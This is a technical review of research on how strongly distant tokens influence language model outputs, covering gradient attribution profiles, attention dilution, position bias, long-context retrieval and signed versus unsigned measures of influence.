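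In the last layer, the final word received all the importance, but the other nine words must still influence the prediction. The scores probably belong to the vectors at each position inside the layer. Only the vector at the last position feeds the output, and by then it contains information from the whole window. Rahimi and colleagues explain the growing importance of recent positions similarly. Their profiles therefore seem to show where information is located at each depth, which may be far from the word it came from.

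Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, compared the words that matter for predicting the next word with those that matter for predicting readers' brain activity. Their main text was a chapter of a *Harry Potter* novel, and contexts contained up to 736 words. They scored every word with integrated gradients and selected the smallest set of words whose scores reached 60% of the total. For next-word prediction, they selected a high proportion of the words near the prediction and at the start of the context, but a low proportion in the middle. For brain activity, the peak at the start was generally weaker.

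Selecting words by their share of the total score makes sense only if no score is negative. The paper doesn't specify how it handles signs, but its ranking probably used absolute values. The scores explain the log-loss, so a positive score should mark a word that made the prediction worse. If the ranking had used signed scores, replacing the highest-scoring words should have lowered the loss. Instead, replacing them raised it substantially, while replacing random words had little effect.

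The peak at the start of the context is weak evidence of long-range influence. Few contexts reached the full length, so the peak represents only a small part of the total attribution. In a context of fixed length, the most distant word is also the first, and the attention sink gives first words extra weight. Varying the context length would help separate the effect of distance from the effect of being first, because the effect of being first would move with the start of the text.

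Some features of the profiles also depended on the attribution method. Llama3.2-1B had peaks at several distances under integrated gradients and gradient times input, but not under SmoothGrad. The peaks also disappeared with shorter contexts and with a different set of stories. Proietti and colleagues attribute these peaks to an interaction between the text and the context length, which raw gradients amplify. Mamba-1.4B lacked a clear peak at the start of the context under integrated gradients but had one under the other two methods.

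### Sensitivity in shuffled text

*How Token Influence Decays with Distance* repeated its measurements on shuffled tokens and found that the power-law profile remained, even though shuffling removed the syntax and made the model's predictions poor. Models with random weights had no such profile. Training therefore seems to produce the slow decay, but the decay in a trained model doesn't depend on the text being meaningful.

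Rahimi and colleagues got a similar result with a scrambled story. In every layer of every model, the average correlation between the profiles of different texts, including the scrambled one, was above 0.99. This is weaker evidence that the profiles are similar when they all share a large peak at the end. Suppose the last of ten words scores 0.55 in two texts. In the first text, four of the other words score 0.06, four score 0.04 and one scores 0.05. If the second text has the 0.06s and 0.04s swapped, the two profiles differ in which of these words matter more, but their correlation is still 0.993.

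Distant tokens also changed the output in the shuffled texts, where their order could no longer help the model predict anything. Sensitivity to distant tokens is therefore not enough to show that distant text helps the model predict. A decay exponent of 0.85 is compatible with distant text either improving the predictions or merely disturbing them.

The normalised profile also leaves out the overall level of sensitivity. If shuffling halved the sensitivity at every distance, including zero, the profile would look the same. To find out whether the model responds more to meaningful text than to shuffled text, a researcher would have to compare the sensitivities before dividing them by their value at distance zero.

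The gain from word order that Barenholtz measured falls at a similar rate to the gradients, roughly as 1/*d*. The gradients decay in much the same way when the text has no order to exploit, so the similar exponents don't show that the two measures have the same cause.

The profile persists under shuffling, which suggests that much of the decay comes from how a trained network handles position. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that influence in an untrained GPT-2 was the same at every distance except zero, but Xiang found decay close to a power law in untrained Pythia models.

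Skrill and Norman-Haignere also found that sensitivity depends on sentence boundaries as well as position. They joined five unrelated 12-word sentences and removed the punctuation and capital letters. In later layers, the influence of a swapped word dropped across the boundary into the next sentence by more than the extra distance could explain. Their measure of this drop rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. The effect was somewhat smaller in natural paragraphs, plausibly because neighbouring sentences there are related. It was no larger at paragraph boundaries than at other sentence boundaries, though the topic did not always change between the ChatGPT-written test paragraphs.

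Sentence boundaries fall at different distances from different targets, so averaging over targets turns these sharp drops into a smooth decline in an ordinary distance profile. Intact and shuffled text can therefore have similar profiles even if the model responds to sentence structure in the intact text, which the shuffled text lacks.

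## Why influence fades with distance inside a transformer

A distance profile that persists after shuffling must have a cause inside the network. One candidate is crowding. The attention weights at a position add up to 1, so each token added to the context leaves less weight for the others.

### Dilution

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. A prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* more tokens gets *P*/(*P* + *t*) of the head's attention. For a 30-token prompt, this share is one half after 30 more tokens, 9% after 300 and 1% after 3,000. Once *t* is much larger than *P*, the share falls as 1/*t*, a decay exponent of 1. The decay is slower closer to the prompt, with an exponent of 0.5 at *t* = *P*.

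Real attention heads favour some tokens over others. If the highest and lowest match scores available to a query differ by Δ, the softmax can give a token at most e^Δ times an equal share of attention, or about 148 times when Δ = 5. Such a head could keep half of its attention on a 30-token prompt until about 4,450 tokens had followed it. As more tokens were added, the prompt's share would fall toward zero.

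### Relay

The tokens after a prompt can read it, and later tokens can read them. Xiang analyses how much this adds, using his comparison of two prompts followed by the same continuation. Let δₗ(*i*) be the length of the difference between the two runs' internal vectors at the *i*-th continuation token, after layer *l*. Before the first layer it is zero, because the continuation tokens are identical. He proves that each layer obeys

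δₗ(*i*) ≤ *K*₁ · δₗ₋₁(*i*) + (*K*₂/*i*) · Σ δₗ₋₁(*j*) + *K*₃ · *P*/*i*, summing over continuation tokens *j* ≤ *i*

The *K*s are constants that depend on the network's weights. The first term is the difference already present at that position. The second is relay, which averages the differences at all the continuation tokens so far. The third comes from reading the prompt directly and shrinks through dilution.

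In the first layer only the third term is above zero, so the bound falls as 1/*i*. The second layer's relay term averages the first layer's values, 1/*j*, over the first *i* tokens. That average is about (ln *i*)/*i*, which falls more slowly than 1/*i*. Each further layer can add another factor of ln *i*.

Xiang also solves a simplified model exactly. In this model, attention is uniform and each layer multiplies what it reads by a fixed gain. The table shows his solution applied to a 30-token prompt, with the gains he fitted to the first three layers of an untrained one-billion-parameter Pythia model (0.66, 0.66 and 0.24). The differences are relative to the value 10 tokens after the prompt.

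| Layer | After 10 tokens | After 100 | After 1,000 | Exponent in the simplified model | Exponent measured in Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.039 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.077 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.106 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The match in layers 2 and 3 is partly built in, since the gains came from the same curves. Layer 1 is a better test, because the gain doesn't affect the shape of its curve and the prompt length is the only free parameter. The best-fitting length was 28.8 tokens, and the real prompts averaged 25.7.

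### The no-hair theorem

Applying the inequality layer by layer gives Xiang's main result. In a network with *L* layers, the difference between the two runs is at most of order

*P* · (log *t*)^(*L* − 1) / *t*

Xiang calls this a conditional no-hair theorem, after the result in physics that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. The theorem is conditional because it holds the text after the prompt fixed. As that text gets longer, the prompt's influence on the next token tends to zero. The proof also assumes that certain internal vectors never shrink to nearly zero, which Xiang checked on sequences with up to 1,024 continuation tokens but did not prove.

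The bound starts to constrain the decay only when *t* is far larger than *P* · e^Δ, which in trained models is beyond any length researchers can measure. In the trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the median Δ is 17–18 in layers 1 to 3 and larger in the deep layers. With a 30-token prompt and Δ = 17, *P* · e^Δ is more than 700 million tokens, but the model can read only 2,048. The exponents measured in trained models therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem. In the untrained model, the median Δ is about 2, so the threshold is a few hundred tokens.

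### What training changes

The next table gives the measured exponents for the 160-million-parameter model at three stages of training.

| Stage | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| After 512 steps | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Fully trained | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

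In the Pythia and Qwen models that Xiang tested, exponents beyond the first layers were about 0.2–0.5 before training and 0.55–0.7 after it, so training makes the prompt's influence fade faster. When distance increases a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.36 reduces the difference by a factor of 5, and an exponent of 0.66 reduces it by a factor of 21.

The rate of fading hardly depended on how much the two prompts differed. In layer 11 of the trained model, the exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a change of one word. Fading was slower for paraphrases, with an exponent of 0.59.

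Xiang then measured the direct and relay parts of the difference separately. In the untrained model, the relay part accounted for 73–97% of the squared difference at the end of the text in layers 2 to 11, and the relay part barely decayed with distance. After 512 training steps, it decayed with an exponent of 0.38–0.52.

In the deep layers of the finished model, the direct part has a decay exponent of about 0.4 and the relay part about 0.2, but their sum has an exponent of about 0.6. The sum can shrink faster than either part because the two point in partly opposite directions far from the prompt, so they partly cancel. Measuring the size of each path separately would therefore make the prompt's influence look more persistent than it is. Part of the opposition arises because any attention that leaves the prompt has to go to the continuation.

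Most of the change in the deep layers happened between steps 128 and 512 (roughly 0.3 to 1 billion training tokens). The first layer began to favour recent tokens later, between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

### Restoring the prompt's share of attention

To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang raised the match scores between continuation tokens and the prompt. At position *q*, he added log[(*q* + 1)/*P*] to each of these scores, which multiplies each prompt token's weight by (*q* + 1)/*P* before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. Around position 3,000, a 30-token prompt gets a hundredfold boost, which offsets the dilution that uniform attention would produce. As a placebo, he gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation.

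| Trained Pythia, 160 million parameters | Exponent, layer 6 | Exponent, layer 11 | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 0.56 | 0.65 | |
| Boost to the prompt | 0.11 | 0.25 | +16.1% |
| Boost to the placebo | 0.34 | 0.53 | +10.3% |

In the untrained model, the boost reduced the exponents to 0.06–0.10. The placebo has some effect because its tokens directly follow the prompt and already carry information from it.

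The prompt's share of attention therefore affects how long its influence lasts. Xiang concludes that the decay requires dilution but no second mechanism. It is less clear from the experiment why the share falls in a trained model. A head that has learned to prefer recent text also gives an old prompt less and less weight, and the boost would counteract that preference as well as crowding.

### Two ways to increase distance

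Xiang's power-law decay in untrained networks seems to conflict with *How Token Influence Decays with Distance*, which found no power-law profile in models with random weights. Both results can be right because distance grows differently in each study.

Xiang keeps the prompt fixed and lengthens the text after it. Under uniform attention, a prompt token's weight falls from 1/100 to 1/1,000 as the context grows from 100 to 1,000 tokens. The gradient study instead compares nearer tokens with farther ones. In a 1,000-token context, uniform attention gives the tokens 10 and 900 positions back the same weight, 1/1,000. The influence profile is therefore flat except at distance zero, where a token's own vector passes straight up through the layers. The word-swap experiments found this shape in GPT-2 before it was trained.

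Combining predictions from many positions would not change this much. If the targets are spread evenly over 1,000 positions, the median weight is about 1/500 for tokens next to the target and 1/1,000 for the most distant ones. This twofold fall over the whole range is far smaller than a power law with an exponent near 1 would give. Relay in deeper untrained networks favours the start of the text, so it would not produce such a decay either. The findings probably do not conflict, but confirming that would require both measurements on the same untrained network.

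Crowding is an effect of the architecture and affects near and far tokens in a context equally, so it can't explain why gradients in trained models fall as a power of distance, with an exponent of 0.7–0.9. The models must have learned to favour recent text during training.

### The pull of the first tokens

The architecture gives early tokens an advantage. The intuition, according to *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), is that an earlier token has more tokens after it, and each of these attends to it and can pass its information on.

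A text of three tokens is enough to see the effect. The table shows how much each token contributes to the vector at the last position when attention is uniform. The bottom row includes the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to the vector already there. That row assumes that the old vector and the attention output have equal weight.

| Network | First token | Middle token | Last token |
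|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The first token gains influence in the second layer because the other two tokens already contain some of its information. Residual connections preserve the last token's own information. Together, these effects make influence U-shaped across the three tokens.

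Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network with attention only, the first token's contribution approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models don't collapse in this way. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the profile of an untrained network with residual connections. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After *H* layers of attention only, the density of influence is

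(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

For one layer, this equals 1 everywhere, and for more layers it rises steeply towards the start of the sequence. Residual connections mix in the profiles of shallower networks and add a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury compared the theory with gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens and found a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's rotary positional encoding, which makes match scores depend on distance, left the profile almost unchanged.

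The U shape remained after training, and the ratio between its peak and its trough grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury takes this to mean that standard training does not overcome the architecture. But training spread the peak at the end over the last 10–15% of the text and added spikes at boundaries between documents, so the trained profile is partly learned. Chowdhury also warns that gradient size does not directly measure how well a model retrieves information.

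Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add positional encodings as a further factor, since encodings that favour nearby tokens shift influence towards the end of the text. They estimated the strength of the residual connection in every layer of trained models and multiplied the layers' mixing patterns together. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch with measured token influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a calculation with attention only. The mismatch is a Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much influence would have to move along the text, and how far, to make the profiles match. Leaving out residual connections is a serious error. As Chowdhury points out, though, numbers from trained models can't show how much of the profile was there before training.

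This early advantage is different from an attention sink, because attention in an untrained model is close to uniform and the first token has extra influence without getting extra weight. Chowdhury calls the geometry the true origin of attention sinks, but Xiang's measurements suggest that sinks are learned. In the layers he tracked, the first token got at most 0.3% of the attention up to step 1,000. By the end of training, it got about 9% in layer 7. The prompt was already fading faster in the deep layers by step 1,000, so sinks can't have started that change. The geometry may still help explain why sinks form at the first token, which every other token can read.

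### Attention weights and causal effects

Each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight to a head's output. If the first token has a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.01, it contributes a vector of length 0.006. A token with a weight of 0.02 and a value vector of length 1 contributes more than three times as much. Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted the decay exponent only around steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, it did not capture influence relayed through other tokens, and afterwards attention sinks dominated the weights.

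*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured attention at distances of 5 to 100 tokens, averaged over all layers and heads. Between 5 and 80 tokens, attention fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in a LLaMA model with 1.2 billion parameters and 82% in OPT-1.3B. At exactly 100 tokens, the LLaMA model's average jumped to 3.7 times its value at 5 tokens, because that distance sometimes landed on the start of the text, which acts as an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya excluded that distance, where the sink would have looked like strong long-range attention.

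They then raised the match scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they thought might pass context along. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but GPT-2 and LLaMA did not improve significantly. OPT improved slightly at short range and got slightly worse at long range. More attention to a token therefore doesn't guarantee a better prediction. The evidence is limited, because they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens. Function words may also have little useful information to pass on. Xiang, by contrast, boosted the prompt whose influence he was measuring, and this had a large effect.

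Dangal and Shakya also tested retrieval. The models read four facts about invented names and then had to rank the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials, LLaMA in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. The gap between OPT and LLaMA is consistent with their attention curves, since attention falls faster in LLaMA and LLaMA retrieves less, though Dangal and Shakya argue that the curves predict the opposite. Attention falls fastest in GPT-2, which also scored worst, but GPT-2 is much smaller than the other two models.

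Comparing distances within one model gives better support for their conclusion. OPT's success rate rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 tokens, while its average attention fell by more than two-thirds. This comparison has a flaw too, because moving the fact farther back changed the spacing between the facts.

Attention still has some use as a guide to influence. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, added up the attention each token received in Qwen2.5-0.5B, weighting it by the length of the vector that each head passes on. After they removed the average effect of position, this total had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the token's total gradient influence, or 0.53 without the weighting. This suggests that attention helps to identify influential tokens, but because the effect of position was removed, it doesn't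 show that attention gives the right distance profile.

### The contribution of the text

Training data cannot be the only cause of the decay, because untrained networks show it too. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the continuation, the exponents of an untrained Pythia model changed by no more than 0.01. Trained models may still inherit some of their decay from the data, since statistical dependence between words in ordinary text also falls roughly as a power law.

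In trained models, the text affects how quickly influence fades. Shuffling the sentences lowered the exponents in layers 8 to 15 of the billion-parameter Pythia model by 0.09–0.18, so the prompt's influence faded more slowly. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives these layers relevant recent material to attend to, which displaces the prompt, but he has not tested this explanation.

The text also has a large effect on which tokens matter. Maiorca and colleagues compared 67 models on the same documents, again after removing the average effect of position. The attention each token received in one model correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the others. In Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism, the gradient influence of tokens agreed with this attention about as well as it did in a transformer.

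Generated text can preserve information that the network no longer takes from the prompt. In a small test with three scenes, Xiang had models continue pairs of prompts that differed in language, style or detail. He then trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a few generated tokens. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language with 81–84% accuracy, but not differences in style or detail. But when both prompts were followed by the same continuation, the effect of the prompt's language on the model's internal vectors faded almost as fast as the effect of a one-word change.

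The language persists because each new token follows text already written in that language. An experiment that deletes the prompt but keeps the generated text could therefore find that the prompt has almost no influence, even though it determined the language of the whole passage.

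## Whether distant text changes answers and judgments

Suppose someone gives a model the whole novel and asks what Ilse does for a living. A correct answer shows that the model can retrieve the beekeeping line. Now suppose the question is whether the neighbours should call Ilse about a swarm in their chimney. If the probability of "yes" is 0.60 both with and without the line, the line has not affected the judgment, even though the model can recite it. If the line raises the probability to 0.80, it improves the judgment, and if it lowers the probability to 0.50, it makes the judgment worse. A retrieval test gives the same result in all three cases. An unsigned measure distinguishes the first case from the other two, but doesn't show whether the line helped or hurt.

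### Moving the answer within the context

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They varied that passage's position in the list and measured the models' accuracy. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage was at the start or end and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without any passages, but fewer when it was given 20 or 30 passages and the answer was in the worst positions.

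Comparing accuracy with and without the passages gives a signed measure of their effect. Added text can turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the net result. Here, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though the text included the answer.

Newer models show much smaller differences. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set-up with 20 documents, five positions and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B but 2.1–3.5 points for seven larger models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Some gaps were wider in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's was 2.7 points in English but 6.2 in Arabic.

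This gap is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, so sampling error alone can make it positive. If a model were right 70% of the time at every position, and its results at different positions were independent, the average gap would still be about 4.8 points. Asking the same questions at every position reduces the error, but gaps of 2 or 3 points could still be mostly noise. The gap is also unsigned, so it doesn't show which position is best. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses a signed measure, recall near the question minus recall at the opening, and reports one case where the usual advantage of recent text reverses.

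Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, reproduced the position experiments with recent models and found that small sets of test topics can hide or exaggerate the effect of order. When a search system chose the documents, as in real applications, the effects of order and context size depended strongly on the model and search quality. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) still found a dip in the middle for three Qwen3 models. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no such dip for instructions at five positions in a file, though it could have missed a small one.

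Position can matter far more when the surrounding text resembles the task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a school maths problem from the end of the context to the middle and filled the rest with other maths problems and their solutions. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 8%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell only from 100% to 96%. In 8,000-token contexts, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their usual accuracy with the problem at the end.

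In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers at the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. The models may often have solved the wrong problem. If so, the surrounding text strongly influenced the output, but moved it away from the correct answer.

### Retrieving a risk without acting on it

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, measured retrieval and influence separately. For each of 12 US companies, they condensed material from the annual report into a short document and wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They then asked models whether to buy, hold or sell:

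influence = sell probability with the risk paragraph − average sell probability with five neutral paragraphs

The neutral paragraphs had the same length and position. Commercial models don't reveal their probabilities for "buy", "hold" and "sell", so Liu and Liu asked the main one, Qwen3.8-max, for the percentage chance that the company would default within 12 months. Both measures keep the sign of the effect, and bad news should produce a positive score. However, the sell probability misses any shift between "buy" and "hold".

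Liu and Liu lengthened the context from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding accounting and legal text unrelated to the company or the risk. In separate runs, they asked the model what the filing said about the matter.

Inserting any paragraph changes the output slightly. To estimate the size of this change, the researchers inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company as placebos. They picked one placebo per company at random, averaged the effects across the companies, and repeated this 2,000 times. They then checked whether the average effect of the real disclosures stood out from these placebo averages. The table shows the influence of the real disclosure when the unrelated text came first.

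| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.105 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.034 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, base version | +0.032 | +0.005 | +0.001 | +0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.016 | +0.009 | +0.005 | −0.006 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +0.047 | +0.018 | −0.012 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3.8-max (percentage points of default risk) | +6.06 | +3.79 | +4.59 | +3.15 |

For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the disclosure's effect was distinguishable from the placebos' effects at 2,000 tokens but not at 32,000 or 128,000, even though the model retrieved the facts for all 12 companies at every length. For Qwen3.8-max, the effect was distinguishable up to 32,000 tokens but not at 128,000, and retrieval hardly changed. The evidence of a decline is weaker for this model because the difference between its shortest and longest contexts was not statistically significant. Qwen3.5-27B kept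 about a third of its original response.

In the 9B base model, only small opposite effects in different companies could be cancelling out in the near-zero average at 128,000 tokens. The 95% interval for that average runs from 0.000 to 0.007, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.006 between companies, so the average absolute effect is at most about 0.007. At 2,000 tokens it is at least 0.032, so an unsigned average over companies would also have fallen at least fourfold.

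In the post-trained version of the same model, the direction of the disclosure's effect does depend on where the unrelated text is placed. At 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the disclosure lowered the model's sell probability by about 0.05 when the unrelated text came first and raised it by 0.01–0.02 when that text came last. Averaging the two arrangements would hide part of the disclosure's influence. Liu and Liu have no explanation for the reversal.

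They also wrote seven versions of each disclosure, ranging in severity from nearly harmless to near-bankruptcy. In the base model, the difference in sell probability between the mildest and most severe versions shrank from 0.23 at 2,000 tokens to 0.04 at 128,000. The direction of the response mostly held, as the model still gave the worse version in a pair the higher sell probability 79% of the time, down from 93%.

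The same pattern could arise if the added text pushed the sell probability close to zero, where a given change in log-odds changes the probability less. Liu and Liu found that the added text made the models only modestly more optimistic, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Real disclosures gave a similar result in the 27B model. Removing one from a 2,000-token excerpt changed the sell probability by 0.037 on average, though the interval narrowly included zero. Removing it from the complete filing had no effect, even though the model could retrieve all 20 disclosures. A complete filing contains more information about the company, which may justify giving one paragraph less weight. The 9B base model did not respond to real disclosures even in the excerpts.

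### Total length and distance

In the main experiment, influence faded about equally whether the unrelated text came before or after the company's material, even though only text placed after that material increases the distance between the disclosure and the decision.

Liu and Liu also varied distance and total context length separately. In an 8,000-token context, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the decision changed its influence by less than 0.0001. Keeping it 1,000 tokens away and lengthening the context to 32,000 tokens reduced its influence by 0.008. Crowding would produce this pattern because it affects near and far tokens alike.

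The evidence that distance doesn't matter is weak, however. The disclosure's total effect at that length was only about 0.007, and the interval for the effect of moving it runs from −0.007 to +0.009, so the experiment can't rule out a proportionally large effect of distance.

### Restating the fact near the decision

Liu and Liu next placed the disclosed facts immediately before the decision question and kept the filing in the context. The table gives the disclosure's influence on the 9B base model.

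| Text added before the decision | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.032 | +0.004 |
| Exact copy of the disclosure | +0.002 | +0.013 |
| The model's own answer to a question about the risk | +0.126 | +0.085 |
| An answer written by the researchers | +0.165 | +0.088 |

Repeating the original paragraph close to the decision barely helped. A short, structured answer to a question about the risk restored the influence, whoever wrote it. The answer differed from the original paragraph in form, wording and focus, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

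A larger increase in the sell probability is not necessarily better, because there is no correct value for how much one paragraph should raise it. Adding the model's own answer made the influence at 2,000 tokens four times as large, although the model already had the same facts in a short text without it. The restatement may have made the model give the risk too much weight.

One of the study's placebos shows how much noise an unsigned measure can contain. Some layers of Qwen3.5 compress the preceding text into a fixed-size running summary. In 2,000-token documents, Liu and Liu replaced the summary of a text containing the disclosure with that of a neutral text, which removed about two-thirds of the disclosure's influence. As a placebo, they swapped summaries between two neutral texts, neither of which contained the disclosure. This changed the decision score by an average of 0.046 in absolute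 value, about a quarter of the disclosure's full influence of 0.191. The signed average was only +0.008, which was not distinguishable from zero.

### Words with an unrecognised influence

Words that seem irrelevant can also change the output. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, had four Qwen and Gemma models write out their reasoning, then deleted earlier words one at a time. They called a word a pivot if deleting it changed the most likely next token, and if the word the model had written was the top choice either before or after the deletion. In one case, deleting "and" cut the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which made "significant" the most likely next word at 12.1%.

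They then asked the same model whether deleting the pivot would change the next word. When the model wrongly answered no, they called the effect phantom context influence. Depending on the dataset and model, this happened for 31–80% of pivots in the Qwen models and 11–46% in the Gemma models. Human annotators looked at 150 of these words and judged 87% superfluous to the reasoning.

Some of these effects may have simple explanations. A small change can reverse the ranking of two words with similar probabilities, as in the example. Deleting a conjunction can also make a sentence ungrammatical, so the model may be responding to the grammatical error. The percentages are shares of pivots, not of all words.

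Jiang and colleagues measure the size of each effect but not its sign. For a single prediction, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. In two example predictions, this divergence had isolated spikes, some at words far from the target, rather than falling smoothly with distance. For a whole response, they use the absolute change in its average log-probability per token.

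Their attempt to improve the models' reasoning shows what the sign of an attribution would add. They suppressed one word of the prompt by setting its stored key and value vectors to zero, then had the model answer again. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on school maths problems.

| Suppressed word | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| The most influential word | 44.2% |
| The most influential word that the model judged irrelevant | 81.2% |

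A high unsigned score can therefore belong to a word that is needed for the right answer, such as a number in the problem, or to one that pushes the model toward a wrong answer. The 8.9-point gain in the last row is a net figure, because suppression changed 23.0% of the final answers, some from right to wrong.

*Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that tokens a model has already generated can push it significantly towards a particular answer, even when they are not directly related to that answer. This bias can also transfer to other prompts. The paper suggests that the model may be using such tokens intentionally, but a push towards an answer does not by itself show intent, or that the answer is right. A signed score relative to the model's chosen answer would be positive for these tokens even if they had led the model to a mistake.

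## Whether cancellation hides real long-range use

The idea that models depend on distant text more than signed averages suggest rests on four claims:

1. Unsigned influence persists at long range.
2. Signed influence fades sooner.
3. The gap arises because real positive and negative effects cancel.
4. The effects that cancel are real use of distant text.

"Use" could mean that distant text changes the model's predictions or that it improves them. Cancellation can hide changes, because a gain of 1 nat on one page and a loss of 1 nat on another leave the average log-probability unchanged. It can't hide an overall improvement, because that improvement is the average gain in log-probability over the targets.

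### How long unsigned influence lasts

Recent gradient measurements mostly support the claim that unsigned influence persists. The median sensitivities in *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* fall with an exponent of 0.7–0.9, and Maiorca and colleagues found even slower decay, with an exponent of about one half to two thirds. They measured each earlier token's influence as the length of the gradient of the true next token's log-probability with respect to that token's embedding, then scaled the scores for each prediction to sum to 1. Between a fifth and a third of the total came from tokens more than 512 positions back. Influence decayed more slowly in larger models, and models without attention showed the same kind of decay.

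Some unsigned measurements, however, show little long-range use. *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers* (2022) added up the absolute slopes for each token in models that read a document in segments and carry a memory forward. With 128-token segments, the last segment received 53.4% of the attribution and the first received less than 0.01%. Earlier text affects the prediction in these models largely through the memory, so the result may not apply to a transformer that attends to every token directly.

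*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that gradients decay exponentially with distance in HypeNet-2B, which combines attention with other layer types. The paper seems to measure a different quantity, though. It takes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the link between two positions, which indicates how strongly training would adjust attention over that distance. The output could still change a good deal if the earlier word were changed. The average response that Sheriff measured in a masked diffusion model also fitted an exponential slightly better than a power law, but only over 64 tokens.

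Unsigned influence therefore seems to last for at least one or two thousand tokens in ordinary trained transformers. Nobody has shown how much of the tail is a noise floor, and these measurements stop far short of 100,000 tokens.

### The gap between published exponents

The table collects decay exponents from both kinds of study.

| Source | Model | Quantity | Signed? | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
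| Barenholtz | Llama-3.1-8B | Gain from word order, in perplexity | Yes | 1.04 |
| Barenholtz | Llama-3.1-8B | The same gain, in nats | Yes | 1.18 |
| Hu and colleagues | Yi-6B | Total gain from added text, in nats | Yes | about 1.35 |
| *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* | Pythia, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Median gradient size | No | 0.7–0.9 |
| Maiorca and colleagues | Several families | Share of total gradient length | No | about 0.5–0.67 |

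The signed exponents are 1.2 to 2.7 times the unsigned ones, as expected if cancellation hides long-range use. But the studies also used different models, texts and ranges of distance. The signed studies lengthen the context, so they measure what a block of text adds when only the nearer text is present. The gradient studies measure the effect of slightly changing one token while all the other text, including older text, stays in place. One study reports medians, which leave out rare strong effects, and Barenholtz subtracts the benefit of scrambled words. Any of these differences could change an exponent by a few tenths.

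No published study appears to plot signed and unsigned influence against distance for the same model and text. Cífka and Liutkus came closest. They ran three models of 117 million to 6.1 billion parameters on eight English documents totaling 20,672 tokens. Most of the improvement in average loss came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens, while the absolute values of their token scores kept falling with distance, roughly as a power law. They comment that loss and perplexity may not strongly reflect the importance of long-range dependencies.

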